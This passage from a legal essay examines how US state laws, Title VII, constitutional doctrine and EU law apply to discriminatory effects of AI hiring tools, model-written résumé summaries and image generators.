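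Illinois has a broader rule with no audit requirement. Its amended Human Rights Act, in effect since January 1, 2026 according to AI Law Tracker, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. Employers also can't use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The act's definition of AI expressly includes generative AI, so a plaintiff doesn't have to argue that a statute written for exams also covers chatbots.

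In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules that set out how disparate impact works under state law in employment, housing, credit and other areas, including when the practice is the use of an automated tool. A lender that no longer faces a federal disparate impact test may still face one in New Jersey.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. They also let a court consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the result. If an employer finds a gap between groups and ignores it, that inaction could count against the employer in addition to the gap itself.

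The second set of rules comes from California's privacy law. Its requirements for automated decisions start on January 1, 2027, the same day as a new Colorado law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Many automated systems may fall outside the California rules because the underlying statute covers only certain businesses.

In 2024, Colorado passed an act that would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. The act never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

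The replacement is narrower. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people the data behind a denial, and let them correct mistakes. These duties could help someone whom a model confused with another person. But none of them involves comparing groups, so a bank could meet all three and still approve one group at half the rate of another.

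Enforcement may also start slowly. The state's attorney general has said enforcement will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because of a suit the AI company xAI filed in April over the earlier act.

### When a manager reads the model's text

If a model summarises résumés for a manager, a Title VII plaintiff would challenge the manager's interview decisions and argue that the summaries were part of the practice that produced those decisions.

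The manager's involvement doesn't automatically protect the employer. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about discrimination against a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's reports lead someone else to dismiss a worker. *Staub* depended on the supervisor's intent, which a model may not have, but its reasoning about causation is still useful because an unbiased person at the end of a process can pass on a bias that entered earlier.

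In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff would have to show that the summaries affected the outcome. If some managers read summaries and others read full résumés for similar jobs, an expert could compare the gaps in interview rates. A gap that appears only where managers read summaries is good evidence that the summaries caused it. If every manager read both, separating their effects would be much harder.

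Newer laws avoid some of this difficulty by defining how much influence a system must have.

| Law | What it covers | A summary that a manager reads |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Practices that cause a disparity | Covered if the summaries affected who got interviews |
| Local Law 144 | Scores, classifications and recommendations that carry great weight | Probably not covered if the summary makes no recommendation |
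| Illinois | AI with a discriminatory effect on employment decisions | Covered if it has that effect |
| California employment rules | Systems that make or help people make employment decisions | Covered |
| California privacy rules, from 2027 | Systems that replace or substantially replace human decisions | Not covered if the manager really decides |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Systems that materially influence important decisions | Depends on the amount of influence |

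Colorado's draft rules of October 6 include a presumption about when a system has had material influence. Jordan Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption goes beyond the statute and asks the state to narrow it.

The dispute matters for generative models because much of what they write is advice that someone can ignore. Without a presumption, an employer could say that the manager would have made the same choice anyway, which an applicant would find hard to disprove. But a very broad presumption might extend the law to a tool that only corrects the spelling in interview notes.

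### Why pictures mostly fall outside the law

Title VII regulates how employers, employment agencies and unions treat workers and applicants. Someone who asks an image generator for a picture of a nurse usually has none of these roles. Title VII covers the developer's own hiring, but the people shown in the generated images are not applying to work for the developer.

The law can still apply to how someone uses a picture. Title VII forbids job advertisements that indicate a preference for one race or sex, with limited exceptions, and the Fair Housing Act has a similar rule for property advertisements.

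In *Ragin v. New York Times Co* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the housing rule to the race of people in pictures. The plaintiffs alleged that 20 years of property advertisements in the newspaper had used thousands of models, almost none of them Black except in menial roles or in advertisements for mostly Black buildings. The court allowed the case to proceed. It asked whether an ordinary reader would take the advertisements to indicate a racial preference, and didn't apply a ratio or require the models to match a benchmark population.

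A landlord that fills its brochures with AI-generated pictures of white tenants could face the same kind of claim, but someone who generates the same pictures for a private slideshow would not.

Federal policy now addresses open content, but it doesn't promote more representative output. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It criticized, for example, an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. The order limits only what the government buys, not what developers offer to everyone else.

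### Would a target be lawful?

A legislature could try to fill this gap by requiring image generators to match a demographic benchmark. Mucher and colleagues, who compared images from three generators with census data, noted two constitutional objections to such a rule.

The first is racial balancing, which the Supreme Court has long rejected as a government goal in itself, most recently in its 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions. That ruling concerned students competing for places, and nobody loses a place when a model draws one more Black lawyer. But a state that ordered developers to draw each race in a set proportion would still be classifying people by race and setting a quota, and would need a very strong justification.

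The objection applies to governments. A private developer can generally decide how varied its pictures should be, just as a publisher can choose the illustrations for a children's book. It has less freedom in decisions about employees. The EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action protected employers that relied on them in good faith, but the agency withdrew them in July 2026 (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). An employer is therefore much safer setting a demographic target for the people pictured on its careers page than for its shortlist.

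The second objection is compelled speech. The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people to express a message they disagree with. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts couldn't use its discrimination law to make parade organisers include a group whose message they didn't want to convey. A developer could argue that choosing how its model depicts lawyers is a similar editorial decision.

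It is unclear whether that argument would succeed. A parade organiser chooses each marching group, while a developer may never have thought about the pictures its model will produce. A company has a stronger claim to be expressing a view if it deliberately trained its model to draw a diverse range of people. The argument is weakest for decision outputs. A company that uses a model to reject applicants is making hiring decisions, and it can't avoid employment law just because the model delivers the rejections in words.

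The usual reply to both objections is that measuring or disclosing something isn't the same as setting a target. Local Law 144 takes this approach to hiring tools and sets no minimum ratio. A similar rule for image generators could require a developer to publish how often each group appears in images generated from a standard list of prompts, without requiring any change to the images.

I think this reply is mostly right, but two things weaken it.

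The first is that a number can put pressure on a company even when no law penalizes it. The EEOC makes this argument about its own data. In July 2026 it voted to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report the race and sex of their workers. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) quotes the agency's claim that the requirement may promote discrimination instead of reducing it. The pressure is plausible, but the same data can reveal discrimination against any group, including white men.

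A disclosure rule can itself compel speech. Courts usually accept requirements to publish plain facts about a product. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports would have forced the companies to take positions on contested questions.

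A count of pictures is closer to a plain fact than a "bias score" is, if the developer can explain how it labelled the pictures. A rule requiring a bias score would be more vulnerable to legal challenge because the developer would have to endorse the state's choice of benchmark. A disclosure rule is therefore more likely to survive if it requires the counts and the labelling method and lets readers choose the benchmark.

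### European law

The European Union's closest equivalent to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's racial equality directive, this occurs when a neutral rule or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Other directives apply similar tests to sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation.

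There is no four-fifths rule. Because of the words "would put", a claimant doesn't always need statistics about people the practice has already harmed, which could help when a model is too new to have a record. The employer's justification must meet a necessity test, so a court can ask whether a less harmful tool would have served the same purpose.

European law also depends less on an identifiable victim. In the *Feryn* case (2008), a director of a Belgian company said publicly that it wouldn't hire immigrants to install its garage doors. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward, because such a statement could deter people from applying. An AI-generated picture on a careers page is much less explicit than that statement, and *Feryn* doesn't establish that it would be unlawful.

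The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and employers will have to arrange human oversight. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027.

The act exempts systems that only perform a preparatory task, unless they profile people, meaning they automatically evaluate personal characteristics such as performance at work. A tool that only converts résumés to a standard layout could qualify, but one whose summaries describe an applicant as reliable or lacking leadership probably couldn't.
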